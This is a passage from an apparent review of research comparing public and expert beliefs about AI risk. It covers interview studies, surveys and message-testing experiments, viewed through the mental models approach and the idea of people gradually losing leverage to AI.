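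Wirz and colleagues analysed forecasters' answers to a few general questions, including what came to mind when they heard the terms "AI" and "machine learning", and how they felt about using such tools in forecasting. Forecasters expressed, in several ways, the worry that AI could replace them or remove them from the forecasting process. Only forecasters have the authority to issue official weather warnings, so one who was no longer part of the process might still sign a warning that a machine had in effect determined. This would be a small example of people keeping formal authority after losing real influence. But forecasters are specialists, and neither team compared their beliefs about causes with an expert diagram.

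*Exploring Patient Participation in AI-Supported Health Care* reports interviews with 21 patients in Basel and 21 AI professionals in Switzerland and Germany. Patients were unsure how much they could influence AI systems, and some feared losing their personal agency. Both concerns were about their say over their own treatment, which is different from the leverage people have when their work is needed. For example, a hospital could need far fewer nurses and still let every patient choose their treatment.

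Other work uses the method's vocabulary or one of its parts. *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence* examines what different groups understand by "explainable", and the "mental model diagrams" in *RiskLens* (2026) show how people would assess the risks of an AI product. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) cite the approach as a reason to explain how a chatbot's health risks arise. Pew Research Center surveyed both the public and AI experts in 2024 but interviewed only the experts in depth.

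None of these interview studies completes as many of the method's steps as the Dutch study of antibiotic resistance, in which Vonken and colleagues carried out the first three. They replaced the interviews with an open-ended questionnaire, which saved busy hospital staff some time, so even a team with little access to its audience could carry out the same steps for AI.

### The FrameWorks interviews of 2020

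The FrameWorks Institute, a Washington nonprofit that studies how to present social issues to the public, has come closest to comparing expert and lay accounts of AI's effects on society. Its methods supplement, *Communicating about the Social Implications of AI*, reports that staff interviewed 11 researchers and advocates for an hour each in August and September 2020. Four were generalists, and the other seven knew about algorithms in policing, child welfare or health care. The MacArthur Foundation, a partner in the project, helped choose them. The staff also reviewed the literature and held a feedback session with people from the field.

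The researchers then wrote a "field story", a list of the ideas that people in the field want the public to understand. The list, published in *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues, 2021), includes the ideas that predictive algorithms look for patterns in past data, that the data often carry society's biases, that oversight is weak, and that governments should regulate or ban some uses.

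In October 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, the staff interviewed 25 members of the public for about two hours each. They began with broad questions about technology and AI, then asked about two of the three fields, much as a Carnegie Mellon interviewer would move from open questions to specific ones. They were looking for "cultural models", assumptions so widely shared that people rarely state them, such as that computers are objective.

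The field story works somewhat like an expert model, because the staff judged public thinking against it, and the cultural models take the place of lay mental models. But the field story is a list, so it doesn't show causal links as an influence diagram would. For predictive policing, one of FrameWorks' examples, the diagram would run from past policing to arrest records, then to the algorithm's forecast, then to where patrols go. The interviewees understood that the data put into a system affect what comes out, but they tended to assume that accurate data must be sound. A coder with a diagram could have marked the link from records to forecast as present and the link from past policing to records as missing, then counted how many interviewees missed the second link. Conklin and colleagues describe this gap clearly but don't count how many interviewees had it.

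The two methods also treat unusual beliefs differently. Researchers using the mental models approach try to hear as many beliefs as possible, then measure how common each one is. The FrameWorks Institute mostly reports models that appear in a large majority of its interviews, and leaves out rarer ones unless it can see why only some people hold them. Suppose 10 per cent of Americans thought that governments might stop needing their citizens. If the 25 interviewees were a random sample, there would be a 93 per cent chance that at least one held this belief. But probably only two or three would, and FrameWorks would probably not have reported it. Its briefs don't mention the idea, but that is weak evidence that nobody raised it.

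### What the public said about replacement

The interviewees in 2020 thought of AI mainly as impressive gadgets. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and Fitbit watches came to mind more readily than robots taking over. The interviewees also dwelt on whether AI would replace people, and some thought this almost inevitable because they assumed that AI would never stop improving.

The interviewees seem to have thought about AI replacing workers mostly from the point of view of someone receiving a service. They expected AI to do better than people at jobs they saw as handling information, such as medical diagnosis or detective work, but not at jobs that called for care. One person found the idea of robots looking after children or patients as unrealistic as "a dress made of water". They expected rich people to buy the best AI and poor people to get cheap machines in place of human staff. Conklin and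 colleagues report nothing about how this would affect the bargaining power of the nurses or social workers who had been doing the job.

Two other findings are more relevant to leverage than they may seem. Interviewees mostly welcomed surveillance, which they thought would catch criminals and child abusers, and hardly anyone mentioned "Big Brother". They also saw government as a protector that should monitor AI companies. In the leverage chain, a government protects its citizens partly because it needs them, so it might protect them less as it needs them less. People who take that protection for granted may never consider that possibility. An interviewer might therefore learn more by asking why governments protect people than by asking about robots.

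### The four mindsets

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (March 2026) describes four ways of thinking, which it calls mindsets. The last column of the table is an inference about how each mindset could affect someone's view of slow change.

| Mindset | What people assume | Possible effect on their view of slow change |
|---|---|---|
| AI as innovation | Technology makes life easier and is basically good | Each new use of AI looks like an improvement |
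| AI versus humans | AI is opposed to people, will take their jobs and will make them "dumber, lazier" and worse at relationships | They expect lost skills and lost work |
| AI as a consumer product | AI is a luxury that some can afford and others can't | They ask who can buy AI, and not whose work employers still need |
| Bad actors, not rigged systems | Technology is objective, so harm comes from people who misuse it | They look for a culprit when many sensible decisions add up to harm |

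The belief that relying on AI makes people lazier contains a real causal link that is also in the dependence chain, from delegation to lost skills. But a person can believe this without having considered that an office might be unable to take its work back, or that everyone else's use of AI might leave her little choice but to use it too.

The 2021 brief does not list laziness among the public's concerns, so people may have begun to worry about it after using chatbots. But FrameWorks also ran focus groups, survey experiments and further interviews to develop its messages, and the 2026 brief does not separate what people said before and after ChatGPT's release. Most of the four mindsets closely follow the 2021 findings, so they may describe the public of 2020 better than the public now that many people use AI every week.

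The brief discusses power a good deal, but participants talked about regulating the industry after the researchers had them read a message about powerful interests that control AI. Their answers therefore don't show that they would have thought of power unprompted.

The FrameWorks Institute also uses a standard that many specialists in gradual disempowerment would reject. It treats fear of an AI takeover as a misconception and recommends telling people that AI is not conscious, since this seemed to reassure them. But gradual disempowerment doesn't require AI to be conscious or to want anything, so the reassurance would not address it. FrameWorks also counts the belief that AI doesn't need humans to function as a misconception. That belief is wrong about today's systems, but Kulveit and colleagues expect humans to become less necessary. If an interviewee said "sooner or later it won't need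 us", a coder using the field story would probably record an error, while a coder using the leverage chain would record a match. FrameWorks chose experts on bias in public services, and a different panel could have led to a quite different list of mistakes from the same 25 transcripts.

### The standards institute's interviews

Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues (2024) interviewed 25 members of the public and 20 AI experts for *Reflection of Its Creators*, a study led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both groups got the same questions, except that experts also described their organisation and work. The interviewer first asked what people thought of when they heard "artificial intelligence". Later questions covered what AI does well, whether participants trusted it, whether it would be good or bad for people and for society, and what worried them.

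Both groups described AI largely by comparing it with traits they considered distinctively human. They also raised ethical questions, mostly by talking about AI as something people make and use. Jensen and colleagues conclude that the two groups saw AI in similar ways but expressed their beliefs slightly differently.

This is hard to reconcile with FrameWorks' finding that the public overlooks the people behind AI. The samples may explain part of the difference. Of the standards institute's 25 lay participants, 20 had at least a bachelor's degree and 17 were under 40, while only 14 of FrameWorks' 25 had graduated from college. The expert and public groups also overlapped in how much they said they knew about AI. Six of the 20 experts rated their knowledge as moderate or lower, and 11 members of the public rated theirs as moderate. With this much overlap, the two groups would probably give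 similar answers even if leading AI researchers and the general public did not.

Asking everyone the same questions lets the researchers compare the groups fairly and report differences between them, but it gives them no standard for judging whether either group has left out something important. If neither group mentioned leverage, for example, the researchers couldn't tell whether the experts had considered the idea and rejected it or had never thought about it.

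None of the planned questions was about dependence, bargaining power or political influence, though participants could have raised all three when asked about their worries. The study was published in October 2024, almost two years after ChatGPT's release, but the interviews took place earlier, so participants may have had little experience with chatbots.

### Resignation in Switzerland

A small Swiss study, *Risk Denial in the Age of AI* (Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson, 2026), is closer to the subject. It is based on interviews with a convenience sample of 13 people from finance, technology, public administration and other fields. Participants recognised some of the risks but felt unable to do anything about them. One asked, "Why expend the effort?" The researchers had expected participants to deny the risks.

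Chatbots were already in use when these interviews took place, and one participant blamed them for making it harder to reach a human being. Another said that people already depended on AI for mundane tasks and wondered whether this dependence would do harm without a law. Someone else thought search engines had reduced the need to remember things and that AI would make this worse. Like the remark about laziness, this comment links using a tool to losing a skill.

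Most participants also expected a future in which AI concentrated power in the hands of multinational companies. Among the interviews with the public, this finding comes closest to lost leverage. But Meier and colleagues list it beside job losses, ecological harm and reduced privacy, and do not report that anyone connected the companies' power with the lost jobs. Someone might expect technology companies to become powerful because they are rich or hold everyone's data, even if employers still needed workers.

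Participants also felt unable to stop AI from spreading, but this doesn't mean they expected it to take away power they now have. A shop assistant who thinks she never had any say over technology may not feel she has anything to lose. Yet even before the interviews, participants agreed strongly that AI companies needed stricter regulation, with an average score of 8.25 out of 10. They seem to have had more faith in governments than in anything they could do themselves. The leverage chain would also cast doubt on a government's willingness to act.

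The evidence is weaker because each person read about an imaginary crisis before the interview. In the three versions, an algorithm discriminated, an AI system exposed personal data, or an AI system meant to relieve an energy shortage caused a blackout. The researchers made the scenarios alarming to provoke defensive reactions. A Carnegie Mellon team would have kept such strong hints until the end. All three crises are also sudden failures, so they may have drawn attention away from gradual harms.

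### From lost jobs to lost influence

None of these studies reports anyone saying that people who are replaced will lose political or economic influence. Interviewees who expected replacement predicted worse care, loneliness or a less meaningful life. None of the published question lists, scenarios or topic summaries connects replacement with a loss of influence either, so it appears that nobody was asked about it.

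The wording of the questions may be partly responsible. When an interviewer asks what worries someone about AI, "it'll take our jobs" sounds like a complete answer. Only a follow-up question, such as what would happen after that, could show whether the person sees unemployment as the final outcome or as a step towards something else.

People may also have a version of the idea that they can't easily express. *From tools to thieves* (2025), which collected Americans' metaphors for AI, starts from the observation that people often struggle to put their views of such complex systems into words, especially when they have little experience of them. A man who says that the robots will take over may be remembering a film, or he may have no other phrase for his belief that the people in charge will no longer have to listen to people like him. Coders can't tell which is true from the phrase alone.

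The weather forecasters said without prompting that they might no longer be part of the process, perhaps because they knew exactly which decisions they were involved in. Other workers might also find it easier to see how people could lose influence in their own jobs than in society as a whole. A payroll clerk, for example, knows who would have to call her if the wages weren't paid.

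## Surveys that compare the public with AI experts

Researchers could use a confirmatory questionnaire, the survey that follows the interviews in the mental models approach, to find out how many people connect AI with lost skills. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) explain in *Confirmatory Questionnaires*, the handbook's fifth chapter, that a hundred or more interviews would give fairly accurate estimates of how common each belief is, but that few teams have the resources for so many. Nobody appears to have written such a questionnaire about dependence on AI or lost leverage. Several large surveys cover public opinion of AI, and two also included AI experts, but they mostly measure how good or bad people expect AI to be.

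### From interviews to a questionnaire

Researchers turn the important beliefs from the expert model and the interviews into short statements that use lay people's words. Respondents then mark each statement on a scale that can run from "true" through "don't know" to "false". The middle answer lets researchers tell gaps in knowledge from misconceptions. If the statement is "radon in a house decays within weeks", answering "don't know" shows a gap and answering "false" shows a misconception. A leaflet might need to address the two differently.

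Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom recommend true/false statements over multiple-choice questions because a list of options is more likely to give away the answer. However, people who repeatedly read a false statement may later remember it as true. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving respondents the right answers before they leave, but they could seldom do this in a survey about lost leverage because nobody yet knows the answers to most of the questions.

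*The Pesticide Risk Beliefs Inventory* (LePrevost, Blanchard and Cope, 2011) shows how a team writes such items. The team took the expert view of pesticides from the literature and the lay beliefs from earlier interviews and focus groups. Some farmworkers in those sessions thought that they could detect pesticides by smell and that their skin kept pesticides out. The team wrote 19 statements from this material. One draft asked whether people could judge a pesticide's danger from its "chemical structure", which the team changed to the family of chemicals it belongs to after reviewers checked the reading level. They dropped another item, about whether a product kills bugs, weeds or plant diseases, partly because an entomologist pointed out that insecticides range from soap to a highly toxic carbamate. A statement about what "AI" can do could easily have the same fault, because the word covers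 both a spam filter and a system that runs a company's accounts.

The sample also has to be much larger than the 24 people in the radon interviews. If a share p of a random sample of n people holds a belief, the margin of error at the usual 95 per cent level is roughly:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

| People questioned | Margin for a belief that half of them hold |
|---|---|
| 24 | ±20 percentage points |
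| 100 | ±10 |
| 1,000 | ±3 |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 |

With 1,000 people, researchers can easily tell a belief held by a third of the population from one held by half.

### Causes and worries

A survey about dependence on AI could include the statement, "If an office leaves its accounts to AI for five years, the staff will no longer be able to do them without it," with the answers "true", "don't know" and "false". It could also include the question, "How worried are you that people will become too dependent on AI?" Only the first item is about a cause of dependence.

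A bookkeeper close to retirement might answer "true" to the first and "not at all worried" to the second. A father might be extremely worried because his daughter talks to a chatbot every night, and have no opinion about accounts. Advice to keep practising the accounts by hand would tell the bookkeeper nothing new and not help the father. Answers to the question about worry can show who cares about a subject and whether concern is rising, but a communicator who had only those answers would have to guess what to explain.

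Some questions mix beliefs about causes with worry. LePrevost and colleagues tested their inventory on 43 people who teach farmworkers about pesticides. One item measured concern about losing the ability to have children. The teachers' average answer was 3.4 on a six-point scale, where 4 or more counted as agreement with the experts. But a teacher could know that pesticides affect fertility without being worried, perhaps because she rarely handles them or does not want children. The scale also had no middle point, so a teacher who didn't know had to lean one way or the other.

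### The German comparison

For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues surveyed 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany or the Netherlands. Each participant rated a random 15 of 71 short scenarios about what AI might do in ten years, such as "destroys many jobs" or "is humorous". They rated how likely, how risky and how beneficial each scenario was, and how good or bad it was overall. The researchers converted the six-point answers to a scale from −100 to +100, so one step on the original scale equals 40 points.

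On average, the academics considered the scenarios more likely than the public did (25 against 13), less risky (19 against 35) and more beneficial (15 against −5). Five of the scenarios come fairly close to dependence or lost leverage:

| In ten years, AI… | Likelihood: academics | Likelihood: public | Risk: academics | Risk: public | Overall value: academics | Overall value: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
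| makes society lazy | −4 | +27 | +10 | +38 | −27 | −36 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 | +44 | +57 | −51 | −46 |
| destroys many jobs | +57 | +46 | +46 | +49 | +3 | −34 |
| is influenced by an elite | +52 | +28 | +57 | +45 | −44 | −40 |
| makes political decisions | +4 | −17 | +55 | +63 | −29 | −50 |

The public and the academics agreed that losing control of AI would be bad, but the public thought it slightly likely and the academics thought it slightly unlikely. Both groups expected large job losses and saw about the same risk in them, but the academics' overall view of this scenario was neutral and the public's was negative. The academics may have pictured machines taking over dull work while the public pictured layoffs, but this can't be confirmed from the ratings. The academics thought it more likely than the public did that an elite would influence AI, so the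 public was not gloomier about everything.

These averages are less precise than the size of the study suggests. Because each person saw only 15 scenarios, about 235 members of the public and 25 academics rated each one. If individual ratings typically differed from the average by 50 points, the academics' average for each scenario would be uncertain by about 20 points either way. The gaps on laziness and control are probably too large to be due to chance, but the 11-point gap on the likelihood of job losses may not be.

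Brauner and colleagues also conclude that the two groups weigh risks and benefits differently. Their figures suggest that this explains little of the gap in overall value. Across the 71 scenarios, the formulas that best fit the ratings are roughly:

academics: value = −7 − 0.48 × risk + 0.80 × benefit

public: value = 1 − 0.50 × risk + 0.71 × benefit

Putting the academics' average risk and benefit into the public's formula gives a value between +2 and +3, higher than the academics' own average of −4. The public's actual average was −20. This lower average therefore seems to come from seeing more risk and less benefit in the scenarios, and hardly at all from caring more about risk.

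The survey by Brauner and colleagues leaves open why the public sees more risk. They acknowledge that they recorded quick emotional evaluations and did not capture people's motives. They drew up the scenarios from expert workshops and earlier research, whereas a Carnegie Mellon team would have interviewed lay people first. None of the 71 scenarios is about being unable to manage without AI, or about workers or citizens losing bargaining power.

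### Two meanings of "mental model"

The journal version of the German study, *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026), describes how the public and the academics construct mental models of what AI can do and how it will affect the world. A mental model in this sense is something like an overall impression made up of ratings, whereas in the Carnegie Mellon sense it is a set of beliefs about what causes what. A person's ratings could show that she expects AI to destroy jobs and to make political decisions, but not whether she thinks one would lead to the other.

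The researchers could hardly recover links between scenarios from the data. Each person had about a 4 per cent chance of receiving any given pair of scenarios, so only about 47 members of the public and five academics would have rated both. Even if those people gave the two scenarios similar scores, they might have been pessimistic about everything.

Ratings of this kind come from the psychometric approach to risk, which Fischhoff helped to found in 1978, long before the radon interviews. Researchers developed it to study how people judge the risks and benefits of many technologies. Rating 71 scenarios on four scales serves that purpose well, and drawing an influence diagram for each scenario would be impractical.

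### What people mean by loss of control

Suppose two people both give "AI can no longer be controlled by humans" a high score for risk. One imagines machines that revolt. The other imagines companies and ministries that slowly stop needing people and stop listening to them, while every machine does what its owner wants. A few invented statements about causes would separate them:

| Question or statement | First person | Second person |
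|---|---|---|
| How risky is it if humans can no longer control AI? | Very risky | Very risky |
| People could lose control only if an AI system disobeyed them | True | False |
| An off switch on every system would solve the problem | True | False |
| Employers listen to workers less once AI can do the work | Don't know | True |

The first person might support a law requiring off switches and feel safe once it passed, while the second would think the law didn't address her main concern.

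Concern about controlling AI can take different forms, including doubts about regulation. In a Pew Research Center survey, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues asked people who rated AI's risks as high to explain why (*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 2025). They put 17 per cent of these people in a category about people's ability to control AI. The man they quote as an example thought that regulation would be too slow to keep up with the technology.

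Many people may get their picture of losing control of AI from films. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed young adults about science fiction and AI, and distinguish the futures people can imagine from those they expect. This distinction matters when interpreting likelihood ratings, because someone who can picture only a robot revolt, and thinks it absurd, will call loss of control unlikely without having considered that it could happen more slowly.

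The ten-year limit in the German study creates a similar problem. A person who expects people's influence to decline over 40 years could reasonably rate loss of control within ten as unlikely. She would then give the same score as someone who thinks it will never happen.

### The American surveys

Pew also surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024 (Rossi, 2026, *When experts and the public see AI differently*). The experts were more optimistic in nearly every area. For arts and entertainment, the gap was about 28 percentage points. The gaps were narrow on trust and social cohesion, where neither group was hopeful.

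The gap on work was much larger. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *A 50-Point Gap*, 73 per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, 50 points more than the public. Part of this gap may come from how people read the question. An engineer may think of someone doing the same job faster, while a clerk may wonder whether he will still have a job. Both could also be wrong about how AI affects workers' bargaining power, or have no view on it, because a tool that makes work more pleasant can still make the worker easier to replace.

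*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, June 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 American adults, conducted for the University of Wisconsin–Madison in October 2025. It did not include experts. Forty-nine per cent of respondents considered AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 24 per cent considered it that risky for themselves. Before answering, they all read a description of AI which mentioned that some systems can work without human supervision and can "replace humans for many tasks". A similar survey about leverage would have to leave this hint out.

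The Wisconsin survey does include some statements about why chatbots make things up that are much like those in a confirmatory questionnaire. For example, 15 per cent agreed that AI "only makes things up when someone uses it in a bad way", 49 per cent disagreed and 36 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed. The statement is false, so the 15 per cent have a misconception about a cause, which resembles the FrameWorks mindset of blaming bad actors for harm. The 36 per cent are harder to interpret because the scale had no "don't know" option. Many of them probably didn't know, and so chose the same answer as anyone who thought the statement half true.

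Responses to another statement could help with the puzzle about control. Forty-two per cent of respondents agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", while 33 per cent disagreed. A person who agrees with this and still considers AI very risky is probably not afraid that machines will disobey people. Eom and colleagues do not report how many people gave both answers, but anyone with the data could count them.

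### What the surveys establish about dependence

The best evidence on dependence comes from Pew's survey of 5,023 American adults in June 2025. Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses and gives a margin of error of 1.6 points, which doesn't account for the people who never joined. Counting everyone who declined or dropped out along the way, the response rate was 3 per cent, so Pew relies on weighting to make the sample resemble the country.

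In the survey, 51 per cent of Americans were extremely or very concerned that AI would make people worse at doing things on their own, and another 31 per cent were somewhat concerned. Only 21 per cent were extremely or very concerned that people would miss opportunities by being too reluctant to use AI.

Without being prompted, 27 per cent of those who rated AI's risks as high also gave the erosion of human abilities and connections as a main reason. Since 57 per cent of adults rated the risks as high, this comes to about 15 per cent of all adults. The share who hold the belief is probably larger, because people were explaining a rating and could leave out other beliefs. But the category also includes weaker relationships, which have little to do with whether an office can resume work it has given to a machine.

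Kennedy and colleagues also asked a question that is close to a statement about a cause. Respondents said whether more use of AI would make people better or worse at four things, and could answer "not sure":

| Ability | Worse | Better | Neither | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking creatively | 53% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Forming meaningful relationships | 50% | 5% | 25% | 20% |
| Making difficult decisions | 40% | 19% | 20% | 20% |
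| Solving problems | 38% | 29% | 15% | 17% |

About half of American adults therefore already believe, in some form, that using AI erodes skills, so a message about dependence would not need to introduce the idea. They were more divided over AI's effect on solving problems and making difficult decisions, the abilities people would probably need most to check an AI system or replace it. Pew did not ask experts these questions in 2025. The closest comparison between the two groups is the German scenario about laziness, where the public was more convinced than the academics.

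Concern doesn't seem to stop people from using AI. In the same survey, 73 per cent were willing to let AI help at least a little with their daily activities, and 82 per cent were at least somewhat concerned about lost abilities, so at least 55 per cent must have been both. They may think that a little help is harmless, or that only other people will lose their skills. The second explanation would fit the Wisconsin finding that twice as many people see a high risk to society as see a high risk to themselves.

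People can worry about losing a skill that they will keep, or lose one without noticing, so these answers do not measure dependence itself. None of the published questions covers the rest of the dependence chain, such as what an office would do if its AI system failed or how long it would take to retrain the staff. The closest is a Pew question from 2025, in which 57 per cent of adults said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. Some may have noticed that other people's use of AI leaves them no practical alternative, which is one of the two routes to dependence in the expert diagram. Others may only have meant that they can't turn off the AI summaries in a search engine.

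## Tests of whether the resulting messages work

After the questionnaire, a team using the mental models approach writes its message and tests it on readers, but few teams get that far. Of the more than 100 papers that Boase and colleagues found in a February 2014 literature search, only 12 tested a message, and none of those was about AI. Other researchers have since tested messages about AI without using the full method, and mostly measured opinions rather than understanding.

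### The method's own record

The 12 tests date from 1993 to 2012. The messages ranged from one-page brochures to booklets of more than 50 pages, and included a comic book about carbon monoxide for people in a Mexican town. Eleven tests measured knowledge. Boase and colleagues report some benefit in all 12 tests. They tentatively conclude that the approach may be useful, but say far more studies are needed. They also warn that researchers may have left disappointing results unpublished.

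A reported benefit can be very small. In a German study, young women read one of two brochures about the contraceptive pill, only one of which was based on the mental models approach. Both groups knew more afterwards, but the brochures did not differ significantly in their effect on knowledge, attitudes or intentions. This result supports giving people a brochure, but not spending months on interviews before writing it.

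Only eight of the 12 studies had a control, meaning something to compare the new message with. Some of the others just compared readers before and after. Five studies reported assigning people at random, which matters because otherwise the groups may have differed from the start. One of the five compared only different formats of the same material, which leaves four randomised comparisons with something else:

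| Subject | Compared with | Gain in knowledge over the control | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radon | A brochure, or an unrelated task | Yes | Readers' comments were more favourable |
| Mobile phone masts | A text about a Swiss abbey, or a newspaper article | Yes | Views of masts and choices about where to put them also changed |
| Sexually transmitted disease | A book with the same content, or brochures | No | Some risky behaviour fell |
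| The contraceptive pill | Another brochure | No | No difference in attitudes or intentions |

The phone mast study compared its text with one about an abbey, which is a weak test because almost any text about masts should teach people more about them. The radon brochure was compared with a stronger alternative, but the readers were undergraduates, few of whom were likely to be deciding whether to test a house. Only four of the 12 studies tested the message specifically on the people it was meant for.

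Even a comparison with a real brochure doesn't show that the mental models approach is better than another method, because researchers rarely said how the other brochure was written. It might have followed a careful procedure or been written quickly.

### Who writes the questions

Researchers often wrote both the message and the knowledge test. Boase and colleagues warn that this favours the new message if the questions cover facts found only in that message.

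Suppose a true/false test has 20 questions. The new brochure covers all 20 and the old one covers 12. Readers of either brochure correctly answer 90 per cent of the questions it covers and guess on the rest, getting half right. Readers of the new brochure average 18 out of 20, or 90 per cent, while readers of the old one average 14.8 (10.8 + 4), or 74 per cent. Both groups learned what their brochure covered equally well, so the whole gap comes from the choice of questions.

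The gap could still be a benefit, since the mental models approach is meant to choose better content. If the eight extra facts would change what people do, the old brochure should have included them, but the higher score means little if the team merely found those facts interesting. An outsider can't tell from the score which is the case, so it would help to have someone else write the test, or to measure people's decisions as well.

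Boase and colleagues suggest giving the control group the same information in another form, and asking people how well informed they feel. The first is sound, though it tests the message's form more than its content. The second is a weaker measure, because a convincing falsehood could also make people feel well informed.

Tests can also show researchers what they have missed. A British team asked workers to say what they were thinking as they read safety information about chemicals. The team learned as much about how the workers saw the risks as it had from its earlier interviews.

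### The sexual health video

In *Interactive video behavioral intervention to reduce adolescent females' STD risk*, Downs, Murray and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned 300 urban adolescent girls to an interactive video, a book with the same content, or brochures already on sale, and followed the girls for six months. They returned to the material after one, three and six months.

The video drew on mental models interviews with young women about their sexual decisions. In *Behavioral Decision Research Intervention Reduces Risky Sexual Behavior*, Downs, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues say the interviews showed that perceived social norms, meaning what the women thought other people did or expected, played a strong role. The team therefore designed the video to help viewers find and use strategies that were acceptable to them personally and socially.

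Girls who watched the video did not score significantly higher than the others on tests of 40 true/false and 15 multiple-choice questions. But they were more likely to report abstaining from sex during the first three months, and reported fewer condom failures during the next three. At six months they were significantly less likely to report having been diagnosed with a sexually transmitted disease. Some other reported behaviour, including condom use, did not differ between the groups.

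The evidence that the video reduced infections is weaker than later accounts suggest. In the 2004 paper by Downs and colleagues, the significant difference was in the diagnoses the girls reported. The laboratory test also found less chlamydia in the video group, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Boase and colleagues write that clinical testing found twice as many diagnoses among the controls, and the team itself later wrote that the video reduced chlamydia infection.

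The trial suggests that people can change their behavior without learning more facts than a control group. Knowledge may still matter, since the girls who got the book had the same information and may have learned just as much. Something about the video may have helped viewers act on what they knew.

The trial also tests the mental models approach only indirectly. The book and the video had the same content, so comparing them tests the effect of the video format. The brochures differed from the video in both content and format, so any difference in results could be due to either or both. The interviews may well have improved the content, but testing this would require comparing two videos, only one of them based on interviews.

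A later trial, which assigned 1,317 young women to watch either an updated video or one about driving, had less encouraging results. After six months, the women assigned to the updated video knew slightly more about condoms, but the two groups did not differ significantly in their reported sexual behaviour. Only 61 per cent watched the full first session and about half answered the six-month survey, so the trial could have missed an effect.

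### Informing and persuading

Informing people means helping them understand a risk well enough to make their own choice, while persuading them means moving them towards a choice the communicator prefers. *New perspectives for motivating better decisions in older adults* recommends that tests in the mental models approach examine whether people understand a message and whether it helps them reach the outcomes they themselves prefer.

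By this standard, fewer infections count as a success because the girls presumably wanted to avoid them. Abstinence is harder to judge because some may not have wanted to abstain.

Maharik and Fischhoff's 1993 test of a brochure about nuclear power on spacecraft is a closer parallel to AI, because readers could do little about the hazard except form an opinion about it. The brochure improved readers' knowledge, but its effect on their attitudes did not differ significantly from that of the control material. This was a good result if the aim was only to help readers understand the subject, though a campaigner for or against the technology might call it a failure.

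An informative message could change many minds without changing average opinion. Suppose 100 people read a leaflet arguing that citizens could lose leverage if AI lets officials stop needing them, and 50 of the readers already favour limits on AI in public offices. Fifteen opponents come to favour limits because they had never considered this risk. Fifteen supporters turn against limits because they had feared only a robot revolt and find the leaflet's argument weak. Support is still 50 per cent, so a survey that measured only support would find no effect.

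### Experiments with messages about AI

People interviewed by the FrameWorks Institute tended to overlook the humans behind AI. The institute tested ways of correcting this and other beliefs on 8,255 people in the United States. Of these, 7,867 took part in three online survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. The researchers randomly assigned them to read one of 32 short messages or no message, then asked about AI, regulation and politics.

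One message explained that people choose the data, design the system, check the results and use them. Compared with reading nothing, two versions of it reduced agreement with the idea that AI doesn't need humans by about 4 and 6 per cent. But people given the longer version had just read that AI "doesn't work without the people who design, test, and use it". Their answers show that some of them accepted this for at least a few minutes. They don't show whether people would remember it or use it in a decision.

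Some of the institute's significant results are probably also due to chance. It compared readers of each of 32 messages with people who had read nothing, on five groups of questions, which makes about 160 comparisons. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about eight of these would look significant even if no message had any effect. The institute does not mention correcting for this.

FrameWorks also measured persuasion by asking whether people supported rules such as independent audits of AI companies' data, and how much a candidate's position on AI would matter to their vote. Some messages told readers to demand stricter regulation. The institute describes its purpose as helping experts and advocates expand their constituencies, build public will and further public understanding, so it is interested in more than whether people understand AI.

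Some critics argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this by showing 10,800 people news headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, and measuring their concern. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, texts about existential threats increased fear of such threats, but people in Britain and the United States remained much more worried about present problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs.

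A message about lost leverage might therefore not reduce concern about job losses. But the experiments don't show whether readers understood how any of these harms would come about.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to know which messages would get people to act, for example by signing a petition. They work for three campaign and advocacy groups, the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they openly aim to mobilise the public. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

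Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. This method ranks messages against each other, so one would have come top even if none could persuade anyone to sign anything. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group and did not measure knowledge or count signatures. The theme averages also depended on a few sentences. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for the mental health theme. Without it, the theme scored about zero, meaning that people chose its messages as best and worst about equally often.

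A message can be unpopular and still work. In the Zurich experiments, texts about existential threats raised fear of those threats, even though Americans in the other survey ranked such messages last. A campaigner choosing a slogan may care most about the ranking, but a communicator explaining an unfamiliar risk will probably start with a message that readers don't find compelling.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that pressure over everyday harms will lead to safety tests and audits that also reduce catastrophic risks. This could work politically even if nobody understands those risks. People in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs could be popular and still leave these views unchanged.

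### Wording and argument

Critics often object to descriptions of AI that make it sound human, such as saying that a system "thinks". *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this language affects readers. The researchers randomly assigned people to read seven or eight pages of articles with or without such language, and asked for their views before and after. A fifth group read articles about the dangers of AI. The analysis covered 815 people who had passed a reading test.

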